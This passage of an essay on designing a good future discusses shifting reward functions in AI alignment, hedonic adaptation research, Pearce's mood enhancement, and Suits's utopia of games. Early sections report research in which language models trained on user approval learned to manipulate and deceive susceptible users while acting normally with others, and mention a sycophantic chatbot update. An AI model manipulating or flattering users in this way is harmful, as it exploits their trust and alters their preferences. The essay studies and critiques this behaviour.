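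Adding the scores of Ana's earlier and later selves gives 12 for each world, so the totals don't favor either one. Different scores would break the tie, but we would still have no reason to think that a point on the earlier Ana's scale is worth the same as a point from the later Ana, who may simply score more generously.

### Rewards that a machine can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of a machine's decisions, the machine takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, which leads to a new situation *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R(s, a, s′)* scores the step. The machine looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total score. In the new model, the reward function also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences,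 beliefs and emotions, and an action can change θ as well as the situation. The same step can then get different scores under different states of mind, and the model doesn't determine which score to use. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently scores this at −100, but he would score it at +100 if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by Bob's judgment at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each step after that, so converting him gives a positive total over any run of more than two steps.

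Using Bob's initial judgement throughout would protect him only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, pushing him back if he begins to have doubts. This rule also doesn't always stop the system from influencing people. A second man, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will coax him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every step at −10.

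The paper compares eight rules and finds a fault in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing people can pay if the run is long enough |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The machine has a free hand to influence them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Old preferences may become locked in, and the person may end up miserable |
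| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help them improve on that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with a ban on influence | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the machine is less capable |
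| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" state of mind | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last rule is the most cautious. A policy passes only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making it worse for another. The rule saves Ana from the beads, because her earlier self objects, but it also denies her the cello.

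These cases and their scores are invented, so they prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the machine knows everyone's preferences perfectly, which makes the result stronger, since more data about people would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell an example, with the mathematics unchanged, so that the same influence seems welcome. The same is true of Ana's beads and cello. Part of the trouble may be that a person in their model can score situations and actions, but cannot directly score a change in her own mind. Ana has no way to say that she is willing to learn from a teacher but unwilling to have her brain rewired.

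Later work has made the worry less theoretical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the models could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that such flattery can harm users' social lives.

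A model may flatter people simply because they reward flattery, so these findings do not show that it sets out to make them easier to please. But training does favour an easier way to earn reward where one exists, and this later work does not supply a ninth rule that avoids the faults of the other eight.

### Pearce's case for better moods

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks we should change people and other animals. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, often find this too extreme. In posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce asks why ending the biological basis of involuntary suffering should be more extreme than greatly extending lifespans or intelligence, which transhumanists already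 favour.

Pearce wants gradients of well-being rather than uniform bliss. People in uniform bliss could not tell good news from bad and would have little reason to do anything. If a person's moods now range from −5 to +5, they might range from +5 to +15 after the change. Her worst days would then be as good as her best days are now, but a quarrel with a friend would still lower her mood and a reconciliation would still raise it, so her feelings would continue to guide her.

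This avoids the problem in Ana's example. A designer who raised her moods in Pearce's way might add ten points to everything, so that she rated her friends 18 and the beads 13. Ana would prefer her friends both before and after the change. The designer would therefore have no excuse to move her to a world that takes fewer resources to run, and she could not complain about the world she ended up in by either her old ratings or her new ones. Critics who treat Pearce's programme as a form of wireheading miss this difference.

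He can also point to living people who are cheerful nearly all the time without being idle or deluded. The evidence on stable levels of happiness suggests that temperament is a large part of the reason. In 2019, Habib and colleagues described Jo Cameron in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. She is a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation who feels almost no pain and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has had a full life, but she has also burned herself without noticing, which suggests that pain shouldn't be removed until something else can alert people to injury.

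Pearce's argument is strongest when he criticizes the way we suffer now. Natural selection set our capacity for misery according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, and we never consented to it. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In *31 Laws of Fun* he observes that an unskilled torturer can cause worse pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can give pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy he considers is to keep pain but make it proportionate, so that touching a hot stove causes a blister but a moment's inattention never puts anyone in a wheelchair for life. Safer surroundings and better medicine could achieve much of this, though making pain proportionate would do less for someone who is severely depressed in a comfortable home.

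Pearce's case rests on the doubtful assumption that raising mood leaves everything else in order. No one has shifted a brain's whole range of moods up by ten points. A father who feels +5 at his daughter's funeral may know that it is the worst day of his life and still not grieve for her in a way he would recognize. People who feel well whatever happens may also put up with worse conditions. Ana, for example, may never get round to leaving world B if it feels better than today's best day.

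### Environments before minds

*Changing Emotions* (Yudkowsky, 2009) warns that a change to human emotions can be described in a few words but would require brain surgery. Yudkowsky likes the idea of new emotions and doesn't think people should keep their present ones forever. He asks whether anyone wants to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. But he argues that such changes are much harder and more dangerous than they sound.

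Yudkowsky illustrates this with a man who wants to become a woman for a week, in mind as well as body. Just to operate the new body, his brain would need new body maps and reflexes, and if he were a martial artist he would have to relearn his skills. Giving him a female mind, as Yudkowsky imagines one, would mean rearranging a vast number of connections. Doing this all at once might replace him with someone else, while doing it gradually would require a series of working intermediate brains that evolution never tested. His memories would also be a problem, because they depend on the circuits that recorded them. Yudkowsky ends up imagining a brain with both sets of circuits, which would be more complicated than any human brain.

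Some readers rejected the example. A transgender woman objected that it assumed gendered behaviour is built into the brain at birth. In her experience, gender identity works like other social identities, such as religion, where we take people at their word when they change. Another reader thought that no fact settles whether the altered person is "still you", and advised people who wanted the experience to decide that it is. Others said that most men who express this wish imagine keeping their own minds. These objections weaken Yudkowsky's example much more than his general point, which requires only that some desirable changes would involve many parts of the brain at once.

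In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises seeing what changing the environment can do before changing minds, and then preferring small mental changes to big ones. *Seq Rerun Changing Emotions* adds, in its summary of the essay, that new emotions are best left until superintelligent help is available, and that even then people should go slowly. The main reason is the risk of getting stuck. Yudkowsky warns, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." People who live in a bad house are annoyed by it until someone repairs it, but a bad change to their emotions may remove the annoyance that would have led them to fix it.

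The rule gives an order in which to try things, and it does not forbid Pearce's programme. When better surroundings have failed to relieve someone's depression, the next thing to try is a modest change to the brain, as doctors already do with drugs. The rule does count against redesigning everyone's moods before anyone has lived for decades with a smaller change. It is also less clear-cut than it looks, because surroundings change minds too. A designer could still produce bead-sorters without directly altering anyone's brain, by controlling what children saw and whom they met.

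### Whether consent beforehand is enough

An obvious safeguard is to alter only people who have agreed to it. This would stop both the designer from changing Ana against her will and the Super Happy People, while still letting an adult volunteer for a higher mood. But it runs into difficulty when the person who agreed and the person who lives with the result want different things.

Carroll and colleagues describe a mild case. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Her first instruction was clear, and she gave it because she expected the second, but she may also have changed her mind for good reasons. If the assistant always follows the earlier instruction, she can't revise her decision, but if it always follows the later one, nobody can use it to make a binding promise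 to themselves.

Alice is much the same person when she gives each instruction. Suppose instead that a man agrees to have his emotions altered for a week, on condition that the designer restores them on Sunday. On Sunday he begs to stay as he is. *Changing Emotions* asks why his past self's wish should bind him now. If the designer restores him, it overrides the only person there to object. If it leaves him alone, it breaks the promise that persuaded him to take part. The best available test is probably to restore him and then ask which state he preferred, since he would have tried both. But he would be judging the week with his old emotions, and he might not be able to remember how it had felt.

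He also may not have understood what he was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a first child, change us so much that we cannot know beforehand what their results will be like for us. People make such choices anyway, and we usually respect them. But people deciding whether to have a child can talk to parents, while the first person to receive a new emotion could not talk to anyone who had already felt it.

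A capable designer can also manufacture consent. A machine seeking permission to alter Ana could spend a year making her lonely, or show her only the happiest of the people it has already altered. It could do either without lying. Her consent would then be a result of its influence, much like Bob's new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. Consent means more when someone other than the designer has informed her and she can refuse without losing anything.

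Not everyone can consent in advance. Children cannot agree beforehand to their education, and Pearce's programme would eventually set the moods of people not yet born. He can fairly answer that they do not consent to inheriting depression either. So a lack of prior consent cannot rule out every change, but it is a strong reason not to change an adult who is able to refuse.

For adults who agree to be changed, the timing also matters. If a few volunteers go first, their friends can see how they turned out and point out any problems, even if the volunteers have no complaints. Nobody unchanged would be left to notice a mistake if the designer changed everyone on the same day.

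## Why happiness fades and what makes it last

A designer who doesn't alter people's minds still has to deal with hedonic adaptation, the drift of feelings back towards their earlier level after a change, while that change remains. A man who wins a fortune, loses it and ends up as cheerful as before has not adapted, because the fortune is gone. A woman who stops liking her new house because the roof leaks has not adapted either, because she has learned something about the house. Adaptation also differs from boredom, since someone who gets a new book every day may stop being thrilled when the parcel arrives but still enjoy reading.

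Happiness can fade because the pleasure weakens, as the smell of bread does for a baker, or because the person's standard rises, so that a kitchen that once seemed luxurious now seems ordinary. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared this to a treadmill, on which people keep walking without getting anywhere. Their essay was about planning the good society, and it implied that if people adapt completely to everything, planners cannot make them lastingly happier by improving their circumstances.

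### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is weak. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 neighbours from the same areas who had not won, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the neighbours rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners also took less pleasure than the neighbours in everyday events such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

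The paralysed people averaged 2.96. Many readers were surprised that this was above the middle of the scale, but it was almost a full point below the neighbours' average. People who retell the result often leave out this difference. The psychologist Dan Gilbert said in a popular talk that lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy a year after the event. A post on Jason Collins's blog, *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, quotes both the claim and Gilbert's admission ten years later that he had misstated the facts.

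The sample was also too small to rule out a large benefit from winning. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) converted the 1978 result into an effect per $100,000 won. They estimated a gain of 0.014 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was worth about $1.18 million in 2011 money, so the estimated gain from a typical win was about 0.17 standard deviations, give or take nearly 0.6, which covers anything from a moderate loss of happiness to a large gain.

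Their own survey was much bigger. In 2016, Statistics Sweden wrote to lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws. The letter did not mention lotteries, and 3,362 players (69%) responded. Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had had the same chance of winning each prize, so any difference in their winnings was due to luck. They published their analysis plan before seeing any of the responses.

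Each $100,000 won raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The benefit did not shrink with time, and was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had won at least eleven years earlier. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were too small to distinguish from zero. Winners were mainly more satisfied with their finances, and adjusting for financial satisfaction removed 73% of the effect on overall life satisfaction.

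These results contradict the strict treadmill, but they fit a milder version in which delight fades but people still count the money as a good thing when they judge their lives. Each player answered only once, at least five years after the draw, so the survey would have missed any early joy that had faded by then. Earlier research on the same Swedish lotteries found that most winners spent the money slowly and cut their working hours only a little, so their lasting satisfaction may depend on still having the money.

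### Which changes fade

Yearly surveys of the same people show more, because they record how people felt before the event. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys, from Germany and Britain, to study people who became disabled. The German survey followed 679 of them for an average of about seven years before the disability and seven years after. Life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and how severe the disability was, and it hardly recovered.

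Lucas and several colleagues had earlier studied other events in the German data. People who married became slightly more satisfied on average, but the gain disappeared after about two years. Widows and widowers took most of a decade to get close to their earlier level. People who lost their jobs remained somewhat less satisfied for years, even after they found new work. Individuals varied a lot, and some newlyweds ended up well above where they had started while others ended up well below. A person who returns to their old level can also have gained a lasting benefit, if their satisfaction would otherwise have declined.

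Ed Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon used findings like these in 2006 to revise the treadmill theory. They argued that most people's usual level of happiness is above neutral, differs from person to person, and can change. They also argued that the parts of well-being can change separately, so someone's mood may return to normal while her life satisfaction stays higher.

A later Australian study (Kettlewell et al., 2020) found this pattern across eighteen kinds of life event. The good feelings from every welcome event faded within two years, but retirement and financial gains continued to raise people's life satisfaction. Separation, financial loss, and illness or injury made people feel worse and less satisfied with their lives, and people did not adapt to them.

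A change seems to affect happiness for longer when it keeps causing new events. A spinal injury interferes with stairs, work and sleep every week, whereas a promotion is news only once. This explanation is incomplete, because a spouse is also there every day, yet the average boost in happiness from marriage fades. Perhaps people come to rely on a good companion without noticing, but find pain hard to ignore.

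### Why a mind might work this way

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an evolutionary explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treated happiness as a gauge that evolved by natural selection to guide choices. In their model, happiness stays within certain bounds, and people cannot feel very small differences in it.

Suppose a forager can tell apart only ten levels of happiness. If those levels must cover everything from 0 to 1,000 berries a day, each level covers 100 berries, and a patch that yields 40 feels the same to her as one that yields 60. If they cover only the range from 40 to 60, each level covers two berries and she can easily pick the better patch. But if she moves to a valley where patches yield about 500, they all put her at the top level, and her happiness no longer helps her choose. The range has to shift upwards, and once it has, 500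 berries feel much as 50 used to.

Rayo and Becker concluded that the best gauge measures success against a benchmark based on anything that helps predict what a person can achieve, including her own past results and those of her neighbours. The model thus explains why people get used to good fortune and why they mind when their neighbours have more.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested a related idea in *The pursuit of happiness*, using simulated agents that learned to find food. Some agents got a reward only for the food. For others, the reward also depended on what the agent had expected and on how the result compared with a level it aspired to. The agents that made these comparisons learned faster and collected more food in many of the simulated worlds, because dissatisfaction kept them exploring. Expectations were especially useful where food was scarce or its location changed.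 But these agents were also less happy, in the sense that their rewards added up to less. They did worse when the comparisons were too strong or when there were many similar options, because they kept searching for something better than what they had.

Neither model shows that human adaptation evolved for these reasons, only that it could have been useful. Under Rayo and Becker's model, the gauge should also reset after a disability, once the person knows what she can now achieve, but Lucas found that it mostly doesn't. Still, both models give a designer a reason not to simply switch adaptation off. Someone who never adapted might get stuck at the top of the gauge and have the same trouble choosing that Pearce expects people in uniform bliss to have.

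### How fast life would have to improve

A simple calculation shows what a utopia would have to provide if people adapt to what they have. Suppose that a person's happiness, measured from its usual level, equals the gap between what she has and what she expects, and that her expectation closes 20% of this gap in each period. One person gets a single gain of 10, while another gets a gain of 1 in every period.

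| Periods | Gap after one gain of 10 | Gap with a gain of 1 each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

The first person is almost back to normal after ten periods. The second person's gap rises towards 5 and levels off, because adaptation removes a fifth of the gap each period, and a fifth of 5 equals the new gain of 1.

Spreading out an improvement does not produce more happiness in this model, even though the model seems to support the rule in *31 Laws of Fun* that every individual's life should get better and better. The first person's gaps, counting the initial gap of 10, add up to 50 over time, and so do the second person's if she gets ten gains of 1 and then no more. Expectation rises by a fifth of the gap each time, so the gaps always total five times the overall rise in expectation. For the same reason, a life that swings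 up and down around a fixed level produces no lasting surplus.

Spreading out gains does help if doubling the gap less than doubles the pleasure. For example, if pleasure is the square root of the gap, the single gain of 10 yields about 30 units of pleasure over time. Ten gains of 1, far enough apart for each to fade before the next, yield about 95.

In "Continuous Improvement" (January 2009), Yudkowsky considered a much harsher possibility, that people notice improvements in their lives only in proportion to how good their lives already are. People notice differences in weight and brightness in roughly this way, which is why a candle is obvious in a dark room and invisible in sunlight. If the same is true of how good life is, a fixed yearly gain will eventually be too small to feel, and people will need a percentage increase instead. Gains of 2% a year for 1,000 years would make life about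 400 million times as good as at the start, while repeating the first year's gain every year would make it 21 times as good.

Yudkowsky then asked how long the universe could supply such growth. If the amount of fun a brain can have grows with the cube of its size, a 2% yearly improvement requires the brain to grow tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so he put the limit at about 28,000 years. This figure is too high because it assumes a brain that starts with one atom. A human brain already has around 10<sup>26</sup>, which leaves about 19,000 years, even if one person could use every atom in the universe. He also mentioned a reply by the economist Robin Hanson, who knew of no law that limits economic value per atom.

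The assumption that people need percentage gains matters more here than the physics, and the evidence for it is weak. People need a bigger change to notice a difference in a heavier weight, but that does not show that a good breakfast must be 2% better next year. A life without improvement also doesn't have to be bad. In the simple model, a person returns to her usual level of happiness once the gap has closed, and Diener, Lucas and Scollon argued that this level is usually above neutral. The Swedish lottery players, most of whom had won small prizes or nothing, rated their happiness at 7.1 out of 10 on average.

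The calculation also overstates the benefit of steady improvement because it assumes that people never notice the pattern. Someone who has had a gain of 1 every year for fifty years will surely expect another, and her expectation may then rise as fast as her life improves. The gap between the two would close completely, and if the improvements stopped, an unchanged life would feel like a loss. To stay ahead of her expectations, a designer would have to improve her life at an increasing rate or in ways she could not foresee.

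### Surprises and things to look forward to

Yudkowsky wrote about unforeseen improvements four days later, in "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises". He had been playing a computer game that showed from the start every ability his character could gain later. He thought this was a mistake, because all the good news arrived at once and he then had a long time to compare his weak character with what it might become. He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which people gain new powers as they grow older. Everyone in the first world knows what the powers are, while older people in the second refuse to talk about some of them. He felt that the second world would give him a stronger will to live, because he would want to find out what happened next.

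People can expect to be surprised, because they can know that good things will come without knowing what they are. This is a problem for the simple model. If a woman correctly expects her surprises to be worth 1 unit a month on average, a month with a surprise worth 3 will exceed her expectations by 2, and the two empty months that follow will each fall short by 1. Surprises can therefore make her happier in the long run only if she keeps underestimating them or enjoys looking forward to them.

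There is some evidence that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) repeatedly asked people how happy they were at that moment while they gambled for small sums. They tested 26 people in the laboratory and then more than 18,000 through a phone game. The money players had built up did not explain their answers. Players were happier when their recent prospects had been good, and happier still when the results had beaten those prospects. On this evidence, announcing a gift produces some pleasure early and leaves less for the day it arrives.

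Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think of a good experimental result to support his idea, but a study already published in 2005 partly supports it. Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues gave strangers a card with a dollar coin attached. Some of the cards seemed to explain the gift, while others left it puzzling. A few minutes later, people with the puzzling card were in a better mood. Yet when the researchers described such situations to other people, those people expected to prefer the explanation. A dollar from a stranger is very different from a future full of secrets, but the finding supports the idea that not quite understanding a good thing can make the pleasure last longer.

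Many of Yudkowsky's readers, including several game designers, disliked the secretive world. One said that hiding the abilities makes players choose without knowing the consequences and then regret it. Others enjoyed planning a character more than playing it. Yudkowsky answered that showing players the full list is one design fault making up for another, since they need it only because the game permanently punishes a wrong choice. But real life contains many such choices too, and someone deciding whether to train as a surgeon needs to know what surgeons do.

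One later reader suggested a reasonable compromise. He wanted to know that marriage exists and that people are often happy with their children, but he would not want to watch a film of his own wedding beforehand. In a utopia, this would mean telling people about anything that affects their decisions and letting them discover the details of pleasant events for themselves. If someone asks for the details anyway, the fact that a surprise might make her happier is a poor reason to refuse.

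### Variety and appreciation

People may not need a constant supply of new gifts if they can get more from the ones they already have. Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2012) tested this idea in *The Challenge of Staying Happier*. In their account, a welcome change loses its effect because it produces fewer pleasant experiences over time and because the person begins to want more. Variety should keep the pleasant experiences coming for longer, and appreciation should slow the growth of new wants. For example, a man who learns to cook should stay pleased for longer if he tries different dishes with different friends and remembers what he used to eat.

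The researchers surveyed 481 students three times over three months. Students who reported varied experiences connected with the change, and who still appreciated it, kept more of their initial gain in well-being. This fits the theory but does not prove that variety and appreciation caused the difference, because a change that is really good for someone will probably bring more varied experiences and be easier to appreciate. Three months is also short compared with a life in utopia.

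An experiment by Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn (2013) gives better evidence of cause, though about something much smaller. Its 55 participants ate some chocolate and came back a week later to eat more. The researchers told some of them to eat no chocolate in between, and gave others a large supply and told them to eat as much as they comfortably could. Those who went without enjoyed the second tasting more than the others did.

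This partly weakens Orwell's argument about the Cratchits, who enjoy their Christmas because they are usually hungry. A week without chocolate provides contrast without making anyone poor. Fasts, seasons and festivals could do the same in a world with plenty of food, if people take part willingly. But chocolate is an easy case, and nobody would recommend a week without one's children or sight as a way to enjoy them more, even if it worked.

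Appreciation has a limit too, because a designer could use it as an excuse not to improve a bleak world. If the residents are unhappy, the designer might give them lessons in gratitude instead of better housing. Appreciation also doesn't show that a life is good, since Ana, whom the designer in an earlier example made to prefer sorting beads, could appreciate her beads very much.

### Mistakes about future feelings

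People choosing between possible utopias would have to predict how they would feel in each. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert named this kind of prediction affective forecasting. They found that people usually overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, and called this error the impact bias.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to residences by lottery, so happier students could not simply choose the better buildings. Before the draw, students expected to be much happier in a desirable building than in an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were about equally happy. The students had concentrated on what differed between the buildings, such as location and appearance, and had given too little weight to things that were much the same everywhere, such as having friends nearby.

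Wilson and Gilbert also argued that people overlook their own ability to recover. After a rejection or a loss, people find explanations and consolations, usually without noticing, so they don't allow for this when they imagine the event beforehand. Good news also affects people less once they have explained it to themselves.

Critics think the bias is partly a product of how researchers ask the questions. Levine and colleagues (2012) pointed out that people predicting how they will feel if their candidate loses tend to describe their feelings about the defeat. If researchers later ask how they feel in general, the answer will be milder because most of their day has nothing to do with the election. When researchers matched the questions, much of the error in predicting the strength of feeling disappeared. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many other studies had avoided this problem and still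 found the bias. The dispute is mainly about the size of the error.

Even if the larger estimates are right, a designer can't ignore what people say. The students who were wrong about buildings might still have been right that losing all their friends would make them miserable. Lucas's findings on disability show that some dreaded events do have lasting effects. The maker of Stephen Grass's genie overlooked the possibility that people's fears could be correct when he let no objection stop the machine.

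### What a designer could infer

The evidence favours relieving continuing harms before adding new pleasures. A designer that cures chronic pain or removes the fear of losing one's home can expect the benefit to last, because the harm would otherwise have kept hurting. A more beautiful house may lift its owner's mood for only a year or two, but she may still be glad to have it when she thinks about her life, as the lottery winners were about their money. A designer that measured only mood would wrongly conclude that the house had done nothing for her.

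Adaptation also does not prove that nothing was lost. Most of the men on Mars would probably have recovered their earlier level of happiness in time, as widowers usually do, but that would not mean their marriages had been worthless to them. Most widowers who are cheerful again after eight years would still want their wives back.

A machine could make worse mistakes if it tried to maximise the gap between what people get and what they expect. It could hold back a cure for blindness and release it in ten small steps so that each year brought good news, but people would spend years unable to see when they could have been cured. Holding something back is harmless only when its whole point is the pleasure of getting it, as with a birthday present. The machine could also erase people's memory of each improvement overnight, as one of Yudkowsky's readers more or less proposed when he asked about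 reliving his happiest moment as if for the first time. His expectations would never rise, so the same gift would delight him every morning, but he would lose any sense of having a past.

A lottery winner becomes richer than her neighbours. If her satisfaction depends on that comparison, much of the benefit might disappear in a utopia that makes everyone richer at once. Economists have argued about this for decades, but they have no data from a country where nobody needs money. In 1974, Richard Easterlin reported that Americans had not become happier on average as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that people in richer countries are more satisfied, with no sign of a point beyond which more income stops helping.

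The studies also cover short periods compared with a life that lasts centuries. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed people up to 22 years after a lottery win. Nobody knows whether the expectations of someone who lived for centuries would eventually settle, or whether she would still compare her life with a childhood eight hundred years earlier.

People may change what they mean by a survey answer over several decades. Someone who rates her happiness at 7 out of 10 in every decade may have adapted to each improvement and be no happier, or she may be happier than before and have a higher standard for a 7. Researchers can't tell which is true from her ratings alone. Asking her which decade she would choose to live through again, and why, would help, although she would be relying on her memory of how each one felt.

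## Challenge and purpose when a machine can do everything better

A superintelligence could give people food, housing, medicine and entertainment in return for little or no effort, much as a lottery gives money to its winners. People would then have nothing they needed to do. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky considered what would be wrong with this.

### Removing drudgery and keeping difficulty

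Yudkowsky begins with the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work while people play wonderful computer games. But games take effort too, so programmers will presumably write software to help players past the hard parts. It would be simpler to make the games easy to begin with. If this continues, people end up staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that we should eliminate low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, rather than eliminate work altogether.

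Some goals matter only because of the result. Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have solving the problem. But goals like this cannot fill an endless life, because each ends once someone achieves it. In the long run, people also need activities that are good while they are doing them. In a footrace, for example, he thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that you run with your own legs and willpower instead of pressing a button.

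It isn't always obvious which work is low-quality. One reader of the essay refused to play games that involve "grinding", repeating easy tasks to collect points, and called it pointless. Yet *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes groups of players grinding together, focused single-mindedly on shared goals. A designer who looked only at the task would probably remove grinding for everyone. It would be better to let people hand over whatever they find tedious and keep the rest.

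Yudkowsky also calls computer games "synthetic work", but another reader pointed out that game developers often treat extraordinarily efficient methods as cheating and try to stop them, while in ordinary work such methods are inventions.

### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had based a theory on this difference. In *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 1978; reissued 2005), he defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal anyone could describe without mentioning golf. It would be easiest to carry the ball there and drop it in. The rules forbid this and require a less efficient method, and the golfer accepts them because otherwise there would be no game. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for play.

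This definition explains why games could survive the arrival of a superintelligence. A machine could put the ball in the hole every time, but a golfer who let it do so would have reached the goal without playing golf. A farmer who wants grain has no such reason to do the work himself, because he would be just as well fed if a machine grew it.

Suits's hero is the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and dies in the winter. In the passages that The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026) reprints, Suits defends him against the hard-working ants. He argues that prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival, and that they try to make these sacrifices as rare as possible. The purpose of work is therefore to make work unnecessary. Suits thought that once machines did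 all the work, people would have nothing left to do but play games. They might still build houses by hand, but because a machine could produce a house at once, carpentry would be an unnecessary obstacle and therefore a game.

Christopher Yorke argued that we cannot form any clear idea of what the games in Suits's utopia would be like. Suits says that nobody there suffers harm or gets bored. Yorke thought this would exclude boxing, games that depend on lying, such as Diplomacy, and games of pure chance. It would even exclude chess, because people would have endless time to study it. The philosopher John Danaher replies on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that boxing does little harm if medicine can repair every injury, and that bluffing in Diplomacy isn't really lying because everyone expects it. People who tire of one game can move on to another. A machine may also solve a game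 in a way people can't follow.

Millions of people still play chess against each other, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and explained that even if he became number one, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. These cases suggest that a superior machine matters little to most players, who never expected to be the best in the world, but much more to someone whose purpose was to be the best.

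Yudkowsky had a different objection to a life of games. Video games had brought him to tears, but he thought that saving the world in a game produced a much weaker feeling than really saving it would, or even than helping one real person. A game's events have no consequences after the player switches it off, and he thought a life made up of such episodes would be one of weak passions. He preferred a life with major events that affect what comes later, such as creating a child, and with feelings that match their importance.

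This is a good objection to games that a player can finish and forget. It applies less to a football club that has had the same rival for a century, or to friends who have played cards every week for thirty years. Their games have no practical use either, but they leave the players with skills, reputations and friendships.

Suits himself had doubts about a utopia of games. Mitchell (2020), in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes a passage in which the people of Suits's utopia decide that lives consisting only of games are "scarcely worth living". They begin to believe that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers. They convince others, ban the computer-made houses, and eventually forget that carpentry was ever a game. Mitchell reads this as a comment on how people draw the line between work and play. The passage also shows why a utopia of games could be unstable.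 Playing a game requires accepting that its obstacles are unnecessary, but people who want their efforts to matter may need to believe that the obstacles are necessary.

But they would not always have to deceive themselves. Someone can know that a machine's table is better and still prefer the one her brother made because she cares who made it.

### Effort and satisfaction

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for the absorption people feel in a task that takes all their skill. In 1989 he and Judith LeFevre reported on 78 working adults who carried pagers for a week and described what they were doing whenever the pagers beeped. The researchers looked for moments when the challenge and the person's skill were both above that person's average, and found that these made up about half of the moments at work but fewer than a fifth of those in leisure. People generally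 felt better at these moments, yet they were more likely to wish they were doing something else at work than in leisure.

Perhaps people don't realise how much they enjoy challenging work, or perhaps they resent having to do it. If they resent the obligation, a utopia could improve on present jobs by making challenging work optional. But the study also suggests that people with free time may not look for challenges unprompted.

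In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely studied how people value what they have built. In one experiment, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box while others received one already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep their box, compared with 48 cents from the others. In another experiment, beginners bid about 23 cents for origami they had folded themselves, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces. The beginners valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued origami by experts.

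Later researchers have replicated this "IKEA effect". Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood (2018) found it in children of five and six but not in children of three and four. But the original experiments involved tiny amounts of money, and nobody has tested whether people still take pleasure in something they made a century earlier.

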